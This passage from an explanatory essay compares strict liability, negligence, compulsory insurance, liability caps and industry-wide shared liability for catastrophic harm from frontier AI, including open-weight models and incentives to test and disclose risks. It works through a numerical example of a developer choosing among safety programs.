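Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whose opposing view appears in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025), argues that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and put smaller developers at a disadvantage. A rule that covers only frontier models would spare most small companies. The Future of Life Institute's bill might even help small companies that build on a larger company's model, because it would void contracts that make them cover the developer's liability.

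Open models are a harder case. Under the bill, a developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, would be strictly liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or modified version. That could discourage companies from publishing models. Ramakrishnan points out that open models let independent researchers study safety and can keep a few companies from dominating the market. But a developer cannot recall a published model or repair every copy, so it makes sense for the developer to consider the danger before releasing it.

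### Bankruptcy and compulsory insurance

Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a developer, the developer has no financial reason to care how much larger it could get. Ramakrishnan thinks a negligence rule works better here, because a developer can avoid bankruptcy by proving it was careful.

In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 percent chance of causing $200 billion in harm and can choose among three safety programs. The table shows the cost of each program plus the average damages the developer would pay, in millions of dollars. The last column shows the program's cost plus all of the expected harm.

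| Program | Cost | Remaining risk | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts require "advanced" | Negligence, if courts require "comprehensive" | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 60 | 60 | 60 | 2,010 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 75 | 50 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 205 | 200 | 200 | 400 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program. Under negligence, if courts require the advanced program, the developer pays $50 million for it and avoids liability, so Ramakrishnan is right that negligence can lead to more care. But the comprehensive program is best for society, and if courts required it, the developer would still choose the basic one, because it would rather risk bankruptcy, at an average cost of $60 million, than spend $200 million on safety.

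Weil proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance before they train or release an advanced system, with more coverage for more dangerous capabilities. An insurance company would have to agree that the risk was acceptable, which would help if a developer's managers were too optimistic.

In the example, $10 billion of insurance on top of the developer's own $5 billion would make the advanced program the cheapest choice, at $125 million, if the insurer priced the policy according to the risk. The developer would choose the comprehensive program only if its assets and insurance together exceeded $37.5 billion.

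Insurers usually rely on records of past losses, which do not exist for AI catastrophes. An insurer that could not tell a safe developer from a dangerous one would have to charge both the same price, so neither would save money by being more careful. Geistfeld (2026) warns in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that insurance problems could cause broad strict liability to hurt the people it is supposed to protect.

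The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits what operators of American nuclear plants owe after an accident. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Only the developer would be strictly liable, and its liability would be capped so that insurers would be willing to cover it. Weil objects that a developer would have no reason to prevent harm beyond the cap. However, bankruptcy already limits how much a company can lose. A $40 billion cap with full insurance would put more money at stake than unlimited liability for an uninsured company worth $5 billion.

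A proposal on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make AI companies pay part of the cost of a competitor's catastrophe. Each company would then gain from sharing safety methods with its rivals. Similarly, the owners of American nuclear plants must all contribute if the damage from an accident at one plant exceeds that plant's insurance. The drawback is that careful companies would have to pay for harm caused by a careless one.

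### Testing and disclosure

Under strict liability, a developer could not escape paying for harm by staying ignorant of its system's faults, the way a dog's owner sometimes can under the scienter rule. It would therefore gain from any test that costs less than the harm the test would prevent, including tests that nobody outside the company has thought of. Negligence creates the same incentive only if a court recognizes that a careful developer would have run the test.

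Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, warns that strict liability for product malfunctions could penalize safety features. A court could find that a product departed from its intended design every time its filter failed to block harmful content. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax". Weil's rule would avoid this problem because it does not require a malfunction, so a filter would reduce the harm the developer had to pay for.

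Developers would still have reasons to hide what their tests found. Ramakrishnan notes that an internal report can help a victim prove that the model caused the harm, and can lead to punitive damages by showing that the company knew about the danger. Weil's formula would not remove the second reason, because it estimates the risk from what the developer knew or should have known. An alarming test result could raise the award by millions of dollars. To discourage developers from skipping such tests, courts would have to assume that the missing results would have been bad.

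Strict liability could also encourage a company to publish a dangerous model. A model run on the developer's servers leaves records that can connect it to an attack, while a downloaded copy may leave none. If victims cannot show which model the attackers used, the developer pays nothing. Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, the developer would also have to consider that a court might find the decision to publish careless.

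For these reasons, Ramakrishnan wants the government or independent experts to check how developers investigate and reduce risks, whatever the liability rule. Weil does not oppose safety regulation, but he wants any such law to say explicitly that it does not prevent injured people from suing.
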